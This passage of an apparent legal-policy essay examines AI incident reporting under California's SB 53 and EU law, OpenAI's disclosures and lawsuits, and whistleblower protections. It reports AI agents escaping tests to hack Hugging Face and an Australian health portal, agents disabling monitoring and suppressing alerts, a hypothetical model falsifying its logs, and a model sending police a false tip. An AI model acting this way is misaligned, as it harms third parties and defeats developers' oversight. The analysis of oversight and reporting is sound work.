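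No AI incident law required OpenAI to call the police. Canada had no such law, and SB 53 was not yet in force. SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered the shooting anyway, because eight deaths are far below its threshold of more than 50 for a catastrophic risk, and nobody had lost control of the model. American privacy law allows, but does not require, a company to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

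The people suing therefore need a different legal basis. They could argue that OpenAI owed a duty of care to the people its user might attack. California's Supreme Court recognised a similar duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a particular woman and then did so. OpenAI could answer that it is not a therapist and that its user had not named a victim. It also handles far more conversations than any therapist does.

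A company has good reasons to be cautious about calling the police. Many people write violent fiction or describe disturbing thoughts without meaning to hurt anyone. If OpenAI reported them all, officers would turn up at the homes of innocent people, and users in distress might stop asking for help. Police are also more likely to take reports seriously if the threshold for making them is high.

But the word "imminent" made OpenAI's threshold a poor test for this case. The shooting happened about eight months after the company flagged the account, so even if its reviewers had correctly predicted the attack and its timing, they could have concluded that it was not imminent. OpenAI later revised its rules and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

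The Journal reported that leaders refused to notify the police, but its account does not describe them forbidding employees to do so themselves. Employees still had strong reasons to accept the decision, because anyone who contacted the police without permission would have been disclosing a customer's private messages and could not have cited any reporting law that required it.

### The Australian health portal

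In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health website, part of the system behind Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four non-profits filed against five AI developers, cites BBC and New York Times stories about this, both published on 23 September.

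How serious the access was depends on what the agent saw, because statistics that do not identify patients are much less sensitive than medical records. California's complaint against OpenAI refers to attacks on foreign government databases storing "sensitive health information". Myrow calls the website a health statistics portal in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* mentions only "non-public data". OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. California disputes this, citing the Australian incident.

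If the reported dates are right, OpenAI told the government 10 to 40 days after learning of the access. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, the notice would have been late whichever day in August OpenAI learned of it. Under California's 15-day rule, the notice would have been on time only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

However, those deadlines probably did not apply. New York's law was not yet in force. The access caused no known death or injury, so SB 53 would cover it only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Australia's data breach law generally puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information. Here that was a government body, which had not noticed the intrusion and so could not have reported it.

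It is not publicly known who at OpenAI decided when to tell Australia, or whether anyone told staff to wait. A company may legitimately need several weeks to work out which of its many agents was responsible, whether the agent got past a real security barrier, and which organisation owns the system. But OpenAI could have sent a brief warning as soon as it had a reasonable suspicion, and the details later. This would have taken little effort and let Australia start checking its own logs sooner.

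### How long other disclosures took

Other developers have had similar incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, KPBS reported, and Google has disclosed a breach during testing.

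The non-profits cite further examples from press reports in their complaint. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The non-profits also say that the reported number of incidents companies were investigating rose from dozens to hundreds, then to thousands. That figure includes both cyberattacks and milder losses of control, so it is a poor guide to how many incidents were serious.

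The table gives the known dates for these cases. A blank cell means the date is unknown, not that the company failed to tell anyone.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim or an authority was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exit agreements | In use by April 2023 | OpenAI wrote them | July 2024, when whistleblowers wrote to the SEC | 17 May 2024 |
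| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | Flagged in June 2025; attack on 10 February 2026 | June 2025 | After the attack | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: Australian health portal | June 2026 | August 2026 (reported) | 10 September 2026 (reported) | 23 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
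| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | | | 30 July 2026 |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August 2026 | | | October 2026 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | | | | By 12 October 2026 |
| Google: breach during testing | 2026 | | | 2026 |

The three months between Anthropic's incident and its publication might include weeks when nobody knew that the tests had reached real systems. If so, the fault was poor monitoring. If Anthropic knew in April, the delay would look much worse. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing when Anthropic found out.

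That date also matters most legally, because reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers or learns of an incident. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company for it. In the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI's August technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If nobody saw those signs, OpenAI did not know of the escapes then, but if an engineer whose job was to watch the agents saw and understood them, it arguably knew much earlier than it claims.

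Companies could plausibly discover incidents late because of how they monitor their tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. If an automated monitor misses an escape, no employee has anything to report, although somebody at the company chose to rely on that monitor.

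### California's investigation of OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta had some authority over OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. In 2025 he let the company restructure under a binding agreement whose security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

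California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI then had to provide information whether or not an event met SB 53's narrow definition. A company can object that a subpoena is too broad or covers privileged material, but it can't treat responding as voluntary.

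The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November. The complaint says that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms.

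Bonta's announcement of the lawsuit called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint describes more than 80 losses of control, which IBTimes UK points out are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could mean only that an agent left its test environment. Some incidents may be trivial and others may be as serious as the Australian one, but the state says OpenAI has withheld the details needed to tell them apart.

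OpenAI told the state roughly how many incidents there had been, and the number was higher than the one it had given the public, so the dispute is mainly about detail. Investigators would also need that detail to find out whether anyone discouraged reporting. External communications show what OpenAI told other organisations, while internal emails could show how employees classified an incident, who wanted to report it and who disagreed. The state does not list any internal emails among the answers it received.

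The complaint does not establish that an executive told staff to give incomplete answers. Lawyers often respond narrowly to a broad subpoena and negotiate over the rest, and they have good reasons to protect trade secrets or descriptions of unfixed security flaws. But an admission of more than 80 losses of control gives the state a strong reason to ask about each one. If the state has described the answers accurately, OpenAI gave it far too little information to judge whether the incidents were serious.

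### What the complaint says about employees

KPBS reported that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This is the allegation closest to an internal directive, but whether it amounts to a violation depends on how OpenAI allegedly discouraged them. A written policy against giving information to a government agency could violate California's Labor Code even if nobody obeyed it. A violation would be much harder to prove if managers merely ignored concerns or favored colleagues who did not raise them. KPBS gives no example of an order, a threat or a punishment.

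The complaint attributes the Hugging Face attack to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. Neither allegation, if true, would show that the company ordered employees to stay silent. A company can move too fast without hiding anything, and employees can learn to avoid unwelcome subjects even if no manager tells them to.

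The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control, so OpenAI did not silence everyone. But their warning is general, and an employee may feel able to say that AI is dangerous while still being afraid to tell the state what a particular model recently did.

Alabama is trying to find such employees directly. One of the 16 requests in its own subpoena to OpenAI is for the names of everyone who has raised safety concerns about any of the company's model tests, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The request has no date limit. The names could lead investigators to people whose warnings OpenAI overruled, who would be the best witnesses to any pressure to keep quiet. But an engineer who raises a concern with her manager may want to fix a problem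 without becoming a witness in a government investigation. If she expects the company to give her name to a state, she may say nothing next time. Alabama could have asked for the concerns first and for names only where it needed them.

Florida has also sued OpenAI, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and reportedly accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings. If managers stopped those warnings from reaching people who could act on them, that would be closer to a gag than what California alleges about the company's culture. Florida makes all its allegations, except those about OpenAI's public statements, "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand. California uses the same phrase for its factual allegations. Both states still have to produce evidence of what happened inside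 the company.

### Whether OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting duty

California's lawsuit is based on two laws older than SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are activities that harm a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's opening summary covers unsafe testing, misleading public statements and obstruction of the investigation, but does not mention a missed incident report.

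The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a court treat the violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. To rely on a missed report, the state would have to show that at least one incident met SB 53's definition. It could not do this just by citing the total of more than 80 losses of control, because a loss of control that injures nobody is not enough.

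Another OpenAI disclosure comes closer to the definition. In early October, according to the Associated Press, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. An agent that hides alerts from its developer during ordinary work, much as Larkfield's hypothetical model did, fits most of SB 53's deception category.

OpenAI could argue that the agents disabled the monitoring openly, or by accident, and so deceived no one. It could also argue that the behaviour did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The second argument would be weaker for OpenAI than for Larkfield, because OpenAI's most capable models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. An agent that can do that and also switch off its monitors is more dangerous than one that writes office software. If the agents had concealed their actions, OpenAI should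 probably have reported the incident.

OpenAI may have sent the incident report. Such reports are confidential, so the absence of a public copy is not evidence that OpenAI failed to send it. The Attorney General is in a much better position to check than the public, because Cal OES may share reports with other state agencies.

The Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking another part of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control. This is an allegation too, and it concerns public documents rather than incident reports. But such assessments could help outsiders judge whether a later incident had increased the risk,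 by giving them an earlier estimate to compare it with.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies stonewalling the state. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, Myrow reported. He also said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Both the state and OpenAI could be telling the truth about the subpoenas, because a company can hold several briefings and still refuse to hand over the documents investigators want. The law firms in the cybersecurity study similarly preferred to answer regulators orally.

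The published reports count in OpenAI's favour. They gave the public far more information than SB 53 requires in a confidential report, and OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack. But Hugging Face had disclosed the breach before OpenAI announced its own role, so OpenAI could no longer have kept the whole incident secret. Its handling of incidents that no victim had noticed is better evidence of what it discloses voluntarily. The Australian case may be one of these, and the state alleges that OpenAI has not disclosed many of the others.

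Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI. He is right that other companies' agents have escaped their tests and that California has sued only OpenAI over it, but that may be because OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack and the company is based in California. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The non-profits' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry.

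Being singled out would not be a defence to the claim that OpenAI obstructed an investigation. Whether Anthropic also lost control of its agents has no bearing on whether OpenAI answered the questions in its own subpoena. The argument is stronger against the public nuisance claim, because a court might hesitate to prohibit one company from running tests similar to those its competitors run.

### What the lawsuit could reveal

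The case was still at an early stage in late November. Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He was repeating the state's accusation, not reporting a judge's finding.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery could reveal when employees first knew of each incident, the messages in which they discussed whether to report it, and any instruction they received, all of which are missing from the public record on these cases.

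Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which makes it riskier for anyone at the company to delete them. But most of the messages in those records could stay private if California and OpenAI settle before trial, unless the settlement requires OpenAI to publish them.

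## Protection for employees who report without permission

An order to stay silent works only while everybody who knows about the incident obeys it. If Larkfield's engineer tells the state about the false logs, the Attorney General can demand the company's records and question its managers. The chief executive's email then becomes evidence against Larkfield. Whistleblower laws are meant to encourage such reports by limiting what an employer can do to the people who send them.

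In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). SB 53, which California passed in 2025, deals with part of each complaint.

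### What employees in California may report

Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which bans gag rules, also forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause for such a report, according to the text on FindLaw. The section is much older than SB 53, but SB 53 gave developers new duties, so employees now have more potential violations to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists among them missed incident reports, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, departures from a company's safety framework, and models released without the required transparency report.

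An executive who blocks a mandatory incident report therefore creates a violation that any employee who learns of it may report to the state. This includes Larkfield's canteen cook, if he overheard enough to have reasonable cause.

Covered employees, who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report some dangers that break no law.

| | Any employee | Covered employee, in addition |
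|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A suspected violation of any law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law |
| To whom outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| To whom inside the company | A supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A supervisor, or another covered employee with that authority |

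Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. It also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no legal violation, so reporting one may not lead to any action.

It is unclear which employees the act covers. It may cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The full text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports the broader reading. The act's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that only damages property. A security engineer could therefore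 be covered because of thefts that her employer would never have to report.

An employee qualifies for protection through her job, and no incident has to happen first. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, therefore partly misreads the law when objecting that people should not have to wait for such dramatic events before they can blow the whistle. But Luskin is right that the danger must be enormous. The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths is too small, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. A cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out does not count, however many people it might kill.

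### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. The exception does not expressly forbid the company from telling the accused person.

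This makes it harder for a chief executive to keep an incident from the board, but the timetable is slow. If Larkfield's engineer used the channel on 1 March, her first update could arrive two weeks after the 15-day reporting deadline, and the directors might not hear about the false logs until the end of May. The channel would help Larkfield report on time only if whoever read her message acted on it straight away.

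The Institute expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. If only four people at Larkfield monitor the coding model, a report that quotes its logs has only four possible authors. The act also does not define "reasonable", so a company could let its legal department run the reporting channel. Complaints made through it that the lawyers had misclassified an incident would then go to the same department.

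SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but it bans retaliation against her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" there is one. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion has used the channel properly, but she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

### What the company risks by retaliating

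Suppose Larkfield dismisses the engineer three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, and says it was cutting her team anyway. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor. Larkfield must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing. A redundancy list from February with her name on it might be enough, but a list from the week after her report would be much weaker evidence.

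She can also ask a court for a quick temporary order to stop the dismissal while her case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues out of reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. This is probably the most valuable remedy in SB 53, because it could let her keep her job instead of waiting years for compensation.

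Section 1102.5 sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion takes in that much in about eight seconds. The penalty comes from the older law, so it may not apply where a covered employee reported a danger but no legal violation. Employees generally have one year from the retaliation to complain to the California Labor Commissioner, according to the commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

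A successful lawsuit could cost the company more, since the court may make it pay the employee's legal fees as well as damages. But Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and she expects expensive disputes over what an employee can recover. She adds that California's courts already let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without having to meet SB 53's definitions.

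Retaliation can also affect an employee's family. The Institute criticises SB 53 for leaving relatives unprotected, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills much of this gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee because a family member reported a violation.

### How European and proposed federal rules compare

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their national laws, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people than California law does, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for helping. A worker may report to an authority without telling her employer first. If she then suffers harm, the court presumes it was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had good reasons for its actions.

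The Directive defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, even if the conduct is technically lawful. This definition is useful against a company that reads its duties narrowly. Workers may also report attempts to conceal a breach. The Directive does not cover a danger that involves no breach, but a covered employee in California could report such a danger if it were grave enough.

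The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions and updates without learning who they are. The Directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

An engineer in San Francisco could send information to the AI Office too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are established. But she would struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer, and SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among its permitted recipients, so she would be much safer writing to California's Attorney General.

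The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would create one, and three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of the following:

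- a security vulnerability that could let somebody steal AI technology;
- a violation of federal law related to AI;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public.

The bill requires no minimum number of deaths. Failing to report an incident to California would not by itself violate federal law, but an engineer could argue that hiding the incident was a failure to respond to the danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary. Luskin adds that the bill would void agreements, permitted under SB 53, that force whistleblowers into private arbitration.

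The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter backing the bill, sent by 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

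Protection could also come from a broader federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included whistleblower protections in a draft they released in June, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

### An engineer who disagrees with the lawyers

On 8 March, a week after Larkfield's engineer found the false logs, her manager tells her the legal department has decided the incident is not reportable. She disagrees. A colleague has shown her tests in which the same model broke into a simulated power grid, so she thinks the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. She is an employee in California, and her job is to monitor the model.

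She should usually start by finding out whether the lawyers knew about the grid tests. If they did not, a short message to her supervisor may solve the problem while Larkfield still has a week to report. The law also protects this kind of internal disclosure.

If the lawyers have seen the tests and still refuse to report, she can write to the Attorney General. As a covered employee, she can report the danger itself, so she does not need to wait for the deadline. A colleague outside the safety team would be better protected after 16 March, when the company's failure to report becomes a violation that any employee may disclose to Cal OES.

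An employee who reports without permission should send the logs, the test results and their own explanation, but leave out any privileged memo from the legal department. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach lawyer-client privilege, and the state can judge the facts without the memo. SB 53 does not require the state to keep the employee's identity secret, though Cal OES accepts confidential submissions and the public cannot obtain covered employees' reports through a records request.

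An employee who reports without permission still risks losing her job. If she were fired, she would have a good legal claim, but it might take years to resolve. Subtler punishments, such as a bad review or a transfer to a dull project, would be harder to connect to her report.

If she worked in Larkfield's Paris office, she could go to the French authorities or the AI Office, and would not have to prove why Larkfield had punished her. She would have difficulty identifying a breach, because the EU's reporting duty applies only after serious harm, and the false logs have hurt nobody. But if Larkfield's model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce that risk. She could reasonably suspect that ignoring a model that deceives its monitors breaks that rule.

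**If she is a contractor**, she loses most of California's protection. Larkfield could end her contract because she reported, and she would probably have no retaliation claim. The Institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. A staffing agency employee placed at Larkfield may be better protected, because section 1102.5 also binds some companies that use other firms' employees. The EU Directive covers contractors, and S. 1792 would too.

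**If her belief is mistaken but reasonable**, for example because a faulty clock made ordinary log entries look false, both California and the EU protect her. The legal department's disagreement does not make her belief unreasonable, since lawyers can be wrong about engineering and may have reasons to prefer a narrow reading. But if they had shown her that the false logs came from a test designed to provoke deception, which the law excludes, she would need a good reason to disagree before claiming that Larkfield had failed to report.

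**If she goes to the press**, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 expressly protects her, even if the danger is imminent. Larkfield could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. In Paris, the EU Directive would generally protect her if she had first reported to an authority and it had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She could go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public. A model that controlled hospital equipment might pose such a danger, but one that wrote office software probably would not.

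### How whistleblowers have behaved in other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in other fields because there are too few in AI to study statistically. Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Beri usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. Where the sources left gaps, the results are given as ranges.

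At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, roughly half suffered damage to their careers, and four received death threats.

Larkfield's engineer fits this pattern if she goes to her manager first and then writes to the state. But whistleblowers are slow compared with companies, which must report incidents within days. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the study made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. A whistleblower is therefore much more likely to expose a hidden incident eventually than to get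 it reported on time.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, mostly American and limited to whistleblowers who succeeded in drawing attention to the wrongdoing, so it cannot reliably show why other people stayed silent. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but this probably reflects who becomes famous more than what whistleblowers want. Two of those four were later identified.

They make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies:

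- pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and set fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law;
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection where there are threats of violence;
- accept anonymous tips, and protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity;
- give the office enough staff and money to process tips well;
- publicise the programme, build trust in it, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

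The recommended rewards would achieve little in California without larger fines. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. At those rates, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's rates, but even the whole fine would not have covered the loss he expected.

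### Where the protection fails

People can report only what they know, so few employees will have anything to tell the state if Larkfield discusses the false logs by phone within a small group, or never switches on the monitor that would have caught them. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. An engineer who has seen one strange log entry is in a much weaker position to report. The outside evaluators whom developers hire to test their models may know more, but SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation.

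Employees may also not know whether the company has already reported. Incident reports are confidential, so an engineer who hears nothing could wrongly assume the lawyers have dealt with the matter, or could send the state a warning it does not need. The Institute thinks SB 53 gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, because doing so would prevent unnecessary complaints. California should require this. A company could tell the covered employees who worked on an incident whether it had filed a report and, if not, why. This would reveal few secrets, since those employees already know most of the facts.

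Enforcing even a strong ban on retaliation requires proving why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and her former colleagues may decide that speaking up is too risky either way.

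Winning a case does not fully repair the damage to an employee's career. A court can award her money or order the company to take her back, but it cannot make her old team trust her or make a competitor hire her. AI is a small industry where many people know each other, so if she is known for going to the authorities, other laboratories may reject her without giving the real reason. Anonymity and quick court orders are therefore more useful to her than compensation years later.

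### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Employers reasonably worry that employees might hand over sensitive information. Evidence of an incident can include details of how a model works or of an unfixed security flaw, and a state office may be easier to hack than an AI laboratory. SB 53 reduces this risk by directing reports to officials instead of the public. The Attorney General and Cal OES must "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to other parts of government. That wording leaves them a lot of discretion, so it would help if the state told employees which evidence it needed. A few pages of logs would often be enough, and an employee would almost never need to send a model's weights.

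Employers also fear mistaken or malicious reports, which could take up engineers' time and damage an innocent company. Rewards might encourage more such reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, so a capable office can receive many useless tips without acting on them. But critics say even the SEC has too few people sorting its tips. A small state office would need technical staff who could tell a deceptive model from a software error.

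Companies can prevent many mistaken reports by explaining why they decided not to report an incident. If Larkfield's lawyers told the engineer why they thought the reporting law didn't cover the incident, she might agree, or point out something they had missed. If they only told her the matter was closed, she would have more reason to report it to the state.

### Whether an AI system should report an incident

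Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so an AI system may be the first to detect an incident. An AI monitor might discover that a model has been deceiving its developer, and then find a manager's instruction to leave the deception out of a report. No whistleblower law protects an AI system, and the company could switch it off or retrain it.

Leading developers publish rules that discourage their models from reporting to outsiders. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing by an AI could be justified in principle. It tells Claude to basically rule it out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to take part. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025,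 similarly tells OpenAI's models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

The false murder tip that an Anthropic model reportedly sent to the Philadelphia police suggests that this caution is sensible. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When people told Claude that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team as though there were an emergency. Newer models make fewer mistakes like this, but they handle far more work. If an AI system handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, it would send the authorities 1,000 false reports a day.

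An AI monitor can be useful without contacting the state. A developer could set it up to send every serious alert to several covered employees at once, and to refuse any instruction to falsify or delete the record. A manager could then no longer hide the incident by silencing one engineer, and the employees who received the alert could take it to the Attorney General with the law's protection. This addresses the strongest argument for having the monitor report to the state directly, which is that the company may have silenced everyone else who knows about the incident.

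## Reporters, auditors and investigators whom management does not control

Whistleblowing works only if somebody is willing to risk her job. A law can make reporting depend less on whistleblowers by making a named person responsible for it and forbidding managers to give her orders about it, so that an order to stay silent does not bind her. The law can also let the authority find out about incidents without the company's help, even if managers order staff to stay silent.

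Other industries have used both methods for decades. The California, New York and Illinois laws rely on them much less and let each company decide who files its report.

### Officers with duties of their own

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to top management. She is the contact point for the national data protection authority and may consult it. An executive who told her not to speak to the authority would therefore put the company in breach of the GDPR, for which the maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

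But the officer does not have to report anything herself. When hackers steal customers' data, Article 33 requires the company to notify the authority, usually within 72 hours. If the directors reject her advice to notify, she has still done her job. European guidance says she should be able to tell top management that she disagrees, and recommends that the company record why it did not follow her advice.

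An AI developer could easily create a similar post. If Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose model falsified its logs, had employed such an officer, the chief executive's email of 3 March could not have bound her. She could have asked Cal OES whether the false logs were reportable, though asking would have been her choice. She would also have needed to be independent of the work she oversaw. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may not hold another post in which she decides why and how the company uses personal data. By the same reasoning, Larkfield should not give the role to the person responsible for launching its models.

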